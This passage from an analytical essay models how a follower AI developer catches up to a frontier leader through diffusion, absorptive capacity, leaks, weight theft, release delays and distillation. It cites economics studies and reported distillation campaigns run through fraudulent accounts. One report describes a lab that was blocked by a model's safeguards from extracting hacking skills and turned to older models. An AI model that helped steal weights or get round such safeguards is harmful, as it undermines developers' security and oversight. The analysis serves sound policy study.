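In the example with six steps, a leader that slows to half a step a month keeps its lead indefinitely, but the gap shrinks towards 2.2 steps and the catch-up time towards 6.8 months. This leaves the leader little more than half the time to respond if something goes wrong. A leader that slows to a tenth of a step a month loses its lead after about 16 months.

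In the full calibration, the leader can cut the share of its compute used for capability research from 50% at full speed to about 0.86% and still stay ahead. If it uses 0.5% for capability research and a quarter for safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is low because the follower's research is weak and the threshold depends on the square of the follower's relative speed. For a follower with half the leader's compute, used equally well, the same formula gives a threshold of 25%.

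### Two followers with the same speed

The follower's current speed is a poor guide to how it would do if the leader halted. Gan compares followers that all start six months behind. All but the last start at the same speed but differ in how much of it comes from diffusion, with their own research making up the rest. The follower in the last row has the leader's compute and no diffusion, and starts faster than the others. The last two columns apply to a pause by both countries in which compute keeps growing and the follower then secretly breaks the pause.

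| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After 12 months of pause | After 24 months of pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0%, equal compute | 1.00 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Less diffusion makes the follower more dangerous to a leader that wants to pause, because the table holds the follower's starting speed constant. A follower that reaches that speed through its own research doesn't slow down as the gap closes, and its research gains from every new chip. In the fourth row, the follower's research capacity is exactly what the leader had six months earlier, so it catches up in six months. The 4.4 months in the last row match the earlier case of two equal developers whose compute grows.

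Gan uses this decline to model an arms-control treaty as a game. In the model, the two countries are no longer willing to cooperate after 18.9 months, because by then they would have too little time to respond to a secret breakout.

A policy that reduces diffusion lengthens the catch-up time, whereas moving down the table shortens it, because the policy brings no compensating increase in the follower's own research. If the leader improves its security so that the diffusion rate halves, and the follower's own research stays the same, the catch-up time rises from 12 to 14.9 months. If diffusion stopped altogether, the no-diffusion formula in the same model would give about 20 months.

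Restrictions on chips act on the other term, the follower's own research. Gan finds that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Under the simple formula, for small changes, a 1% cut in own research adds 1% of the raw lead to the catch-up time, and a 1% cut in the diffusion rate adds 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. These effects are equal when the catch-up time is twice the lead, and a 10% cut in either then adds about 0.6 months. The comparison leaves out what each measure would cost and whether it could work. Controlling chips at a border might be a good deal easier than stopping researchers from talking.

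### Where the calibration comes from

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026. The group describes it as a set of tentative proposals from most of a week's work. *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead in capability at about 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would take "approximately a year to catch up" if the United States halted. Both estimates are judgments, and the proposal gives no calculation for them. The 18-month takeoff also comes from the proposal, where it is a number chosen as an example.

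The AI Futures Project bases its judgment about a year on the view that much of China's progress comes from diffusion, through American algorithms and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). It infers that catching up would take longer than the lead suggests. Gan takes the year as given and calculates that diffusion must be important. The 81% therefore puts a number on the group's belief and is not independent evidence for it. Gan states that the model implies the share and that nobody has measured it.

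Diffusion's share is also sensitive to the lead and the catch-up time. In the simple formula, only the ratio of the two matters. With a catch-up time of 12 months, the share is 94% for a lead of four months, 80% for six and 58% for eight. A six-month lead would also give 58% if the catch-up time were nine months, and zero if it were six. The assumed length of the takeoff matters much less. With 36 months instead of 18, Gan gets a diffusion rate of 11.2% and a share of 82%.

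Another reason to doubt the high share is that the follower's own research in the calibration is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would make it. Research speed in this model scales with the square root of compute. In its *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project gave the main Chinese project half to two thirds of the leading American company's chips. With half the leader's chips, used equally well, the follower would have 0.71 of the leader's research speed. On the figures above, such a follower needs no diffusion and catches a halted leader in six months. The scenario is fictional and Chinese developers may use chips less efficiently, but the gap between 1.7% and 50% is large. An estimate that the follower would take a year to catch a halted leader therefore looks optimistic, unless the follower depends on the leader as much as the calibration implies.

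There is evidence that followers improve faster where they are further behind, but it does not establish that spillover is the cause. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used data from LM Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, and from OpenRouter, which records which models people use. They found that developers improve more in the categories where they lag their competitors, while still keeping particular strengths. Spillover in proportion to the gap would produce this pattern, but so would developers who learn nothing from each other and put effort where they lose the most comparisons or where easy improvements remain. Raman and colleagues explain convergence by diminishing returns to investment, in a model with no transfer of knowledge. Noise could also produce some of the pattern, since a category in which a model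 scored badly by chance will tend to look better next time.

In Gan's calculation, the leader's speed does not depend on how much the follower learns, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets openness change how hard competing laboratories race. The calculation also keeps δ constant however large the gap becomes. This is generous to a follower whose AI is far behind, because it assumes that a laboratory with much weaker researchers can still absorb a tenth of everything it lacks each month. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2005) allows for the possibility that a country with too little human capital falls further behind the leader instead of catching up.

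## Catch-up limited by what the follower can absorb

Economists who study firms have long doubted that a company with weak researchers can use whatever knowledge it obtains. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued that companies fund research and development (R&D) both to make discoveries and to be able to learn from other people's. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they used that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use.

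Their argument starts with individual learners, who take in new knowledge more easily when it connects to something they already know. Students who had learned the programming language Pascal, for example, learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. In a company, whoever picks up an idea must also explain it to colleagues, who need enough background to follow.

Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates the equation from 1989:

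z = M + γ × (θ × ΣMj + T)

Here z is the knowledge a firm gains in a given period and M is its own research. ΣMj is its competitors' total research, θ is the share of that research that becomes available to others, and T is knowledge from sources outside the industry, such as universities. Absorptive capacity, γ, is the fraction of the available knowledge that the firm can use. It rises with M, though by less and less, and is lower when the knowledge is hard to learn.

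Suppose a follower does 20 units of research, its rival does 100, and half of the rival's results become available. If the follower could use all of the available results, it would have 70 units in total, and halving its own research would reduce this only to 60. Dreyfus uses the formula γ = 1 − e^(−M/d), where γ is the share of available results the follower can use, M is the follower's own research, and d is the difficulty of learning. With d at 40, the follower can use 39% of what is available and has about 40 units in total. If it halves its research, it can use only 22% and has about 21. Under this formula, a follower that does no research can't use any of its rival's results.

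Cohen and Levinthal called the extreme case of this lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to use new knowledge from it again. It can no longer judge which developments matter, so it sees no reason to return, and each year away makes returning more expensive. They quote Robert Reich on Monsanto's exit from one kind of silicon manufacturing: "once off the technological escalator it's difficult to get back on." They argue that hiring doesn't fully solve the problem, because newcomers take time to learn how the firm works.

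### What the survey evidence supports

Cohen and Levinthal had no direct measure of how much firms absorb, so they tested the idea using R&D spending. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to learn. They combined Federal Trade Commission records of R&D spending from 1975 to 1977 with a survey in which American research managers rated how much various sciences and outside sources mattered to technical progress in their line of business. The sample covered 1,719 business units in 318 firms.

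Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder for a firm to use than applied ones such as metallurgy, because basic researchers don't aim at a firm's particular problems. The spending data fit this assumption. In one estimate, each extra point of relevance on the managers' seven-point scale was associated with R&D spending that was higher by 0.19% of sales for a basic science and lower by 0.08% of sales for an applied one. Computer science was an exception, an applied field whose results followed the pattern of the basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that this was because it was progressing rapidly, and firms need a larger research staff to keep up with a faster field.

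They also analyzed four industries separately. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms did more research where knowledge leaked more easily, although the result fell just short of statistical significance in one of the three estimation methods. Earlier theory had treated leaks only as a reason to do less research.

This evidence shows what firms spent. We can only infer that the spending made them better at learning, and firms might have spent more in those industries for other reasons. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, list later studies that support the inference, including one of industries in thirteen rich countries and a case study of drug companies. Another found that local firms learned most from foreign-owned ones when the technological gap between them was smallest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that catch-up is faster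 the further behind the follower is. *R&D/Returns Causality*, a study in management science, raises a puzzle about the standard statistical test, which finds that firms gain more from rivals' research when they do more themselves. A firm that does half of an industry's research should have little to learn from rivals that each do 5%, yet the test implies that it gains a lot from them. One possible explanation is that the test measures something innate in the firm, a sort of organisational IQ, instead of absorption.

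Leahy and Neary also criticize the equation for making the fraction γ depend on the firm's own research but not on how much rival research there is to absorb. A laboratory would therefore use the same fraction of its rival's discoveries even if the rival made ten times as many. This assumption seems optimistic when AI research is accelerating.

### A family of catch-up curves

Benhabib and Spiegel worked with countries instead of firms, and a country's education plays the part of a firm's R&D. Let B be the follower's level divided by the leader's, so that B is 1 when they are equal and close to 0 when the follower is far behind. Spillover then adds the following to the follower's growth rate:

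(c/s) × (1 − B^s)

The coefficient c sets the strength of catch-up and rises with the follower's education, while s sets the shape of the curve. At s = −1, catch-up is proportional to the plain difference, as in Nelson and Phelps. As s approaches 0, the formula approaches the log-gap form, with c replacing the diffusion rate δ. At s = 1, catch-up saturates, and spillover adds at most c to the follower's growth, however far behind the follower is. The cap for any positive s is c/s.

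The table shows where the gap settles if c is 0.10 a month and the leader's own research raises its capability faster than the follower's own does by a constant margin.

| Form of catch-up | Spillover's contribution to growth | Leader's lead if own growth differs by 5 points a month | By 9 points | By 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gap (s = −1) | c × (1/B − 1) | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
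| Log gap (s → 0) | c × x | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Saturating (s = 1) | c × (1 − B) | 2 times | 10 times | grows without limit |

In the last column, the leader gains 15 points a month through its own research and spillover can give the follower back at most 10, so the gap widens by at least 5 points every month indefinitely. The follower still improves faster than it would alone, but it can never match the leader's pace. The other two forms always have a rest point, because a follower that falls further behind eventually learns fast enough to keep up.

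For a close follower, the three forms give almost the same result. When the follower has 90% of the leader's capability, spillover adds 1.1, 1.05 or 1.0 points a month, depending on the form. Observing close competitors is therefore a poor way to find out which form is right.

Benhabib and Spiegel explain the cap through the cost of imitation. In an earlier model by other economists, copying an idea becomes almost free for a follower that is far enough behind, because it can pick the easiest ideas first. Benhabib and Spiegel instead set a minimum cost, so the speed of catch-up can't exceed the follower's spending on imitation divided by that minimum.

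The cap could still overstate how much the follower can learn. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, describe a model by Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes in which the further behind a country is, the more skilled workers it needs to catch up. Learning could then slow down with distance instead of levelling off. Aghion and Jaravel add that a follower with very little absorptive capacity may have no reason to build more when outside knowledge increases, so greater openness by the leader would not necessarily help it.

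### The test on 84 countries

Benhabib and Spiegel estimated s from the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't account for, in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. They measured education by average years of schooling among people over 25. In their November 2002 draft, they estimated s at 2.3 and 3.2 using schooling in 1960, and at about 1.2 using average schooling over the period. They concluded that the data favour the saturating form.

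All four estimates lie at least 2.2 standard errors above −1, so the level-gap form fits badly. But they lie only 1.4 to 1.7 standard errors above 0, so the data barely distinguish saturating catch-up from the log-gap form. The distinction matters because only the saturating form allows a country to fall behind permanently. When Benhabib and Spiegel added controls such as climate and openness to trade, the catch-up effect survived, but the separate effect of education on a country's own innovation became less certain.

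They calculated from their preferred estimates that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to grow at least as fast as the United States, the leader. Other versions of the model put the threshold between 1.29 and 2.75 years. Of the 27 countries below 1.78 years, 22 did grow more slowly than the United States over the next 35 years. The exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria.

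This is less impressive in context. The draft's text gives 49 of 84 countries as outgrowing the United States, but its own table of growth rates shows only 32. By that table, 81% of the countries below the threshold lost ground, but so did 29 of the 56 above it, or 52%. Some of those 29, such as Switzerland and New Zealand, don't contradict the model. They started with around 90% of American productivity, and in the model a country that starts closer to the leader than its rest point drifts back towards that point. Benhabib and Spiegel also estimated the threshold from the same growth records they then compared it with, and they say that the comparison is not a formal test.

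American schooling rose between 1960 and 1995, which sped up the leader's own innovation and raised the estimated threshold for other countries from 1.78 to 1.95 years of schooling. Of the 27 countries below the threshold in 1960, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it in 1995. Schooling in the other 23 had grown faster than the threshold.

Years of schooling are a crude measure of what a country can absorb. *Innovation, technology diffusion and poverty traps* (Messinis and Ahmed, 2010) compared such measures within Benhabib and Spiegel's model, using data from 70 countries, and found that an index of adults' cognitive skills best explained trends in technology growth.

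### From firms and countries to AI developers

To absorb an idea, an AI developer has to notice it, work out how it fits with its own methods, and run experiments to check that it works there. The follower's staff, computing power and automated researchers limit how fast it can do this. It uses the same resources for its own research, so in the two-developer model, its absorption speed can be proportional to its research speed.

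The evidence for this translation is indirect, because none of these studies looked at AI laboratories. The data on firms and countries support the general claim that learning from others takes skill and effort, and Cohen and Levinthal's point about fast-moving fields suggests that the effort rises when the leader speeds up. The translation also assumes that chips and AI researchers can stand in for schooling and that absorption speeds up in full proportion to research. The numerical values below are assumptions too. In the country data, the cap matters most for countries very far behind the leader, as Mali was behind the United States in 1960. An AI company that trails by a few months is much closer to the leader than that.

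The simplest way to add a limit is to put the saturating curve into the model of two developers with equal inputs. With a constant diffusion rate and the log gap, only the leader's speed decided whether a small lead grew. With the cap, the size of the lead matters too. If η is 0.5 and c is 0.10 a month, all gaps close while the leader grows by less than 10% a month, and all gaps widen once it grows by more than 20%. In between, there is a tipping point, a capability ratio below which the gap closes and above which it widens:

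tipping ratio = 1 / (g/c − 1)²

where g is the leader's growth rate. The ratio is 25 when the leader grows 12% a month, 4 at 15% and about 1.6 at 18%. As the leader accelerates, the tipping point therefore moves down towards the follower. In the running example, with its six-month lead, the two meet just before month 9, and the gap starts to widen. Under the log-gap form with the same rate, that happened almost two months later.

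### A tipping point that does not depend on speed

A fixed c still treats absorption as work that AI does not speed up. Suppose instead that it speeds up exactly as much as the follower's own research. Let p be the growth the follower gets from its own research, g0 × A_follower^η. The follower's total growth rate is then

p × (1 + κ × x)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the fraction of the log gap the follower closes per unit of its own log progress. With κ = 1, a follower that improves by 1% through its own work also closes 1% of the log gap. At the start of the running example, own research supplies growth of 7.7% a month and spillover another 4.0%.

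With equal inputs, the follower's own research runs at e^(−ηx) times the leader's speed, so the log gap changes at the rate

dx/dt = g × [1 − e^(−ηx) × (1 + κx)]

The leader's growth rate g multiplies the whole expression, so it affects how quickly the gap changes but not whether the gap grows or shrinks. For small gaps, the bracket is close to (η − κ) × x, and the lead grows only if η is larger than κ. A tenfold speedup of research does not change this condition, because it also speeds up absorption tenfold.

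For large gaps the outcome can reverse. Each increase in the log gap multiplies the follower's research speed by a further factor below one, whereas the amount it has to learn grows only in proportion. The tipping point is where the two balance:

e^(ηx) = 1 + κx

For κ = 1 and η = 0.5, the solution is a log gap of 2.51, so the leader is about 12 times as capable as the follower. At that gap, the follower's own research runs at 28% of the leader's speed, and spillover multiplies its progress by 3.5, which is just enough to keep pace. The table shows how different starting leads change by the time the leader is 100 times as capable as it was at the start, which takes 18 months in the running example.

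| Leader's capability relative to the follower's at the start | After the leader has improved 100-fold |
|---|---|
| 1.69 (the running example) | 1.08 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7.1 |
| 15 | 21 |
| 50 | about 450 |

The gap between leader and follower changes slowly near the tipping point. A tenfold lead is below that point, but the follower closes little of the gap even while the leader improves 100-fold, so a modest setback could push the lead past the tipping point.

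The tipping point depends heavily on κ, which none of these studies estimated for AI. With η at 0.5, the tipping point is a twofold lead if κ is 0.6 and about a 107-fold lead if κ is 2. If κ is below 0.5, every lead widens, so there is no tipping point. The tipping point also depends on the shape of the catch-up curve. If the follower's learning levels off with distance, so that 1 − B replaces x in the formula, the tipping point for κ = 1 falls from 12-fold to 2.6-fold. If learning depends on the plain difference in levels, every gap closes and there is no tipping point. Benhabib and Spiegel's estimates for countries are evidence against that last version, but they give little reason to prefer either of the other two.

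These results assume equal resources. A follower with fewer chips does less research and also absorbs less. With κ = 1 and η = 0.5, a follower that researches at 90% of the leader's speed at the same capability settles at a 1.3-fold gap, provided the gap never exceeds about sevenfold. Below about 82% of the leader's speed, the follower falls behind without limit, whatever gap it starts with. A follower with half the leader's compute, which would research at 71% of the leader's speed in Gan's model, would need a κ of at least 1.3 to avoid this.

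These results depend on the steep value of η. With Forethought's median of about 0.05, the same follower with half the compute would settle at a gap of about 1.6-fold, and the tipping point for equal developers would be too far away for any real lead to reach.

The tipping point matters most if the two developers automate research at different times. Suppose the leader automates first, at the start of the running example, and its research immediately becomes eight times faster, the median jump in Forethought's estimates. With η = 0.5 and κ = 1, the gap passes 12-fold in less than two months. A follower that took longer than that to automate would still get the same eightfold jump, but by then its AI would be too weak to absorb the leader's work fast enough, and it would keep falling behind. With η = 0.05, the follower would also lose ground until it automated, but would then start to recover.

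## Partial leaks, theft, and access to the leader's models

In the catch-up models, spillover depends on how far behind the follower is, but some knowledge spreads in ways that have little to do with the gap. A researcher who changes employers remembers the old laboratory's recent findings, however far behind the new one is. A thief who copies a trained model gets the whole model. A paying customer can use the leader's released model the day it comes out.

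### A fixed share of each discovery

The leak share, β, is the fraction of each new discovery by the leader that the follower also gets. If g is the leader's growth rate, then

growth rate of A_follower = g0 × A_follower^η + β × g

Here, ideas from the leader add to the follower's growth, as δ × x did under proportional catch-up, but the amount added depends on the leader's speed instead of the gap. In *AI 2027*, this channel is the Chinese intelligence agencies' "constant low-level poaching of algorithmic secrets". In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, β is the share of a rival's research that becomes available, multiplied by the share of that research the follower can use.

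When two developers have equal inputs, the follower's own research runs at e^(−ηx) times the leader's speed. Subtracting the follower's growth from the leader's gives

dx/dt = g × (1 − β − e^(−ηx))

so the gap widens when

x > −ln(1 − β) / η

The follower's weaker AI slows it by some fraction of the leader's pace, and the leak restores a fraction β of that pace. In the running example, the follower's AI does research at 77% of the leader's speed, so a six-month lead widens if β is below about 23% and closes if β is above it. Spillover had to supply the same 23% to keep the capability ratio constant under a shrinking lag. The leader's speed does not change this threshold, just as it does not when absorption speeds up along with research.

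The table shows the leader's capability relative to the follower's.

| Leak share | Tipping point | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.04 | 3.1 | 16 |
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.69 | 1.88 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 1.56 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 1.83 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 2.04 | 1.69 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.62 |

A 10% leak is too small to stop the lead from growing, but it more than halves the lead at month 18.

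With fewer chips, the follower needs a larger leak. If it has half the leader's compute, its research speed at the same capability is 71% of the leader's, and the threshold in the example rises from 23% to 46%. A lower η reduces the threshold much less for this follower than for one with equal compute. At Forethought's median of about 0.05, a follower with equal compute needs a leak of only 3% to close a six-month gap, but one with half the compute still needs 31%, nearly all of it to make up for having fewer chips.

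A constant β is a strong assumption when research accelerates. If leaks happen at human speed, as Kokotajlo argued, and people can pass on only a fixed amount each month, β falls as the leader speeds up. In that case, a leak that starts at 30% narrows the gap for only about five months, after which the lead grows.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends the idea to many developers, using a matrix that describes how strongly each developer's progress feeds back on itself and how much passes to each of the others. Closed laboratories in this model have strong internal feedback and weak exchange, which corresponds to a low β in the two-developer model.

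### Leaks of what the follower already knows

The last entry in the table is suspect. At a leak share of 30%, the follower overtakes the leader in month 16, and two months later it is 1.6 times as capable. This happens because the equation adds 30% of the leader's discoveries to the follower's own work even when the two are level. But two equally good laboratories working on the same problems will make many of the same discoveries, and a follower gains nothing from a leak of what it already knows. Gan avoids the problem by ending diffusion once the follower is ahead.

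How much duplication matters depends on the order of discoveries. Suppose first that both developers make the same discoveries in the same order. Everything that leaks from the leader is then still ahead of the follower, which uses it on reaching that point. With β at 30%, the follower has only 70% of each step left to do, so it advances 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast as its research alone would allow. The tipping point stays the same, because 1.43 times the follower's research speed exceeds the leader's speed exactly when the follower's research speed is more than 70% of the leader's. The follower in the example catches up in month 14. It then stays level with the leader, because no leaked discoveries remain ahead of it.

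If the developers make discoveries in different orders, a follower that is behind overall will already know some of what leaks. For illustration, suppose the new share of each leak is 1 − B, where B is the follower's capability divided by the leader's. At the start of the example B is 0.59, so 41% of what leaks is new. The leak share needed to close the six-month gap then rises from 23% to 57%, and if β is below 50%, even the smallest lead widens. Nobody has measured the overlap between AI laboratories, and the rule 1 − B is only a convenient guess. Still, the example shows that an estimate of how much leaks is not enough without an estimate of how much of it is new.

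### Theft as a jump

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Stealing the weights therefore transfers the model's capability, including all the research labour it can do. In the two-developer model, a theft resets the follower's level to the leader's on the day it happens and is not part of either growth term. The log gap drops to zero, however large it was. A theft can therefore let a follower catch up even if it has fallen too far behind to absorb the leader's ideas.

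In *AI 2027*, China's leaders think they may be able to steal model weights from OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, only once, because OpenBrain would detect the theft and improve its security. They must choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, and waiting for a better model that may be too well protected to steal. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

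In the running example, a follower with fewer chips can gain by waiting to steal the leader's model. If the two developers have equal chips, one theft makes them equally capable from then on, whenever it happens. If the follower has half the chips, the gap reopens after the theft, and a later theft leaves it less time to grow before month 18. With no theft, the leader is 44 times as capable as this follower at month 18. A theft at the start reduces that to 13 times, a theft at month 6 to 7.6, and a theft at month 12 to 3.5. However, the leader may secure its model while the follower waits.

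Setting the follower's whole software level equal to the leader's probably overstates what the follower gains from theft. A developer's software also includes training methods, data and tools, which the weights contain only indirectly. A follower with a stolen model has the leader's AI researchers but may not know how to train their successor. *AI 2027* instead estimates a gain of nearly 50% in research speed, which is a more cautious measure of the benefit.

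If thefts can happen repeatedly, the model needs a rate. Let thefts occur at random, on average μ times a month, and suppose that the follower does no research. Its capability at any date is what the leader had at the time of the last theft. The probability density for that theft having happened s months ago is

μ × e^(−μs)

This is the same as the weight on the leader's past levels for a pure copier under proportional catch-up, with μ in place of δ. The follower's expected log capability is therefore the same moving average, with a mean lag of 1/μ months.

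When the follower catches up through occasional thefts, the gap at any given time can be far from the average. Suppose the leader grows 10% a month and a theft happens every 10 months on average. Steady diffusion at the same rate would settle with the leader 2.7 times as capable as the follower. With thefts, there is a 10% chance that the last one happened within about the past month, which leaves the leader at most 1.1 times as capable, and a 10% chance that it happened more than 23 months ago, which leaves the leader at least 10 times as capable.

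If the follower also does research, the averages no longer match exactly, but the spread matters even more. In the running example with equal chips and μ = 0.10, there is about a one in six chance that no theft happens in 18 months, in which case the leader is 16 times as capable as the follower. If a theft does happen, the two developers are level. Diffusion with δ = 0.10 gave a ratio of about 2 at that date, unlike either outcome.

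Real thefts are unlikely to be independent of one another. In the scenario, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team after the theft, which makes another theft less likely, and a constant μ doesn't capture this change.

### Building on the leader's released models

Whitfill's fast follower builds on the leader's latest model without paying for its predecessors. If the leader sells access to that model, the follower does not need to steal it. Whitfill asked whether anyone had explained how a leader could prevent this, legally or technically.

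Such a follower can gain from the released model in two ways. It can distil the released model into its own, which transfers capability. It can also have the released model write code and run experiments, which supplies research labour. The two belong in different terms:

growth rate of A_follower = g0 × A_worker^η + δ × (a_released − a_follower)

A_worker is the level of the best model the follower can use as a researcher, whether its own or the leader's. The variables a_released and a_follower are the logarithms of the released model's level and the follower's level. The term with δ represents distillation, which works like proportional catch-up except that the target is the released model instead of the leader's best one. Distillation stops when the follower reaches that target.

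If the leader releases every model immediately, and the follower has equal chips and uses the models for research labour but not distillation, both have equally good AI researchers and grow at the same percentage rate. The leader stays 1.69 times as capable while the calendar lag shrinks, as it did when copying kept full pace with research. Access to the leader's models therefore stops the gap from growing, which is much of what Whitfill claims, but it does not give the follower the lead. The follower has better researchers, but it still has to make or copy the discoveries that went into the released model. To overtake, it would need distillation to supply most of those discoveries, and then more chips or better ideas than the leader.

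The usual reply to Whitfill is that the leader can keep its best models to itself. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does this with Agent-2, and a note adds that companies often release a model a few months after they have the internal results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *When AI Builds AI* that developers often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them to the public. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of companies that agree to slow down, treats this delay as a strategic variable. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting.

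The table shows the leader's capability relative to the follower's when the follower uses the leader's models as researchers after a delay. The two developers have equal chips, and there is no distillation.

| Release delay | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 1 month | 1.76 | 1.94 | 3.4 |
| 3 months | 1.88 | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| 6 months or more | 2.04 | 3.1 | 16 |

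In this example, access to the leader's models doesn't help the follower if they are released six months late, because by then the follower's own model is as good as the released one. Release delays also limit distillation. With a three-month delay, the leader's internal model is 1.3 times as capable as its released one at the start and about 6 times as capable by month 18. A follower that only distils stays at least that far behind the leader.

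This favours the reply over Whitfill's argument if progress accelerates and the leader is willing to hold models back. With η at 0.05, a three-month delay would set the follower back very little. Withholding a model also means giving up its sales, and it works only if no other company near the frontier sells a comparable model.

### What developers have reported about distillation

Public evidence about distillation comes mostly from the companies that sell the models and from the US government, and it describes traffic to the models more than what distillation achieved. OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, it accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride", according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google claimed that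 a single campaign sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed published account. It attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This suggests that the delay in this channel depends more on when the leader releases a model than on how long the follower takes to notice, although collecting outputs is only the first step.

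By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, and over 23 million by Moonshot. In June it had told the US Senate about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. To make up the difference in July alone, Alibaba would have needed almost 4 million exchanges a day, but the peak Anthropic reports is nearly 3 million. Anthropic therefore probably found more of the earlier traffic after writing to the Senate.

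Anthropic also describes other developers using Claude for research labour, which is the part of its account closest to Whitfill's argument. It says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its model-development infrastructure and advance its research on model architecture, and that SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. American security agencies similarly say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software development.

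Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which the general public cannot use. This supports the reply to Whitfill, although a company can report only the attempts it detects. Restricting a released model had a more limited effect. Anthropic says that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) gave up trying to extract Claude Fable's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. The legal part of Whitfill's question also seems open. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic suggests legislation to clarify that such campaigns are illegal.

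NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and says that it significantly shortens their timelines. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. Some of the agencies' dates also seem inconsistent. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it came out in August 2025. American companies may distill Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper claim that Thinking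 Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

The most contested case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Five days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI president says Kimi K3 ‘pretty good’*). The next day a White House official accused Moonshot of improper use of American models, and the security agencies later claimed that it had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. At the end of September OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but could not tell whether all the users belonged to one group. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the campaign began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July.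 The peak came too late to have helped train the released model.

None of these claims is an estimate of the diffusion rate. A count of exchanges doesn't show how much worse the follower's model would have been without them. Anthropic says that its own research produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected, but it gives no figure for their size. Its policy paper estimates that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by cutting off both illicit chips and illicit model access, but it doesn't estimate the effect of each separately.

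The pattern of a follower's abilities might be more informative. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that Kimi K3 scores close to the frontier on popular benchmarks but lags far behind in mathematics and in an independent British test of hacking skills, which could suggest distillation. But the same pattern would also appear if Moonshot had learned nothing from its rivals' models and had concentrated on the skills that popular benchmarks test.

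## When spillover changes the leader's own progress

In the models so far, knowledge flows from the leader to the follower without affecting the leader's own progress. In reality, the leader can also learn from the follower. Leaks also change how much a discovery is worth to the company that makes it, and so how much research it chooses to do. Both effects can change the speed of the whole field and the gap between the two developers.

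### Knowledge that flows both ways

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by the mathematician Mikhail Burtsev, begins with a single developer that makes a small extra gain in capability. Burtsev combines the two forces behind the acceleration exponent, better AI researchers and ever harder discoveries, in a reproduction number, which works much like the one for an epidemic:

R = χ × w / σ

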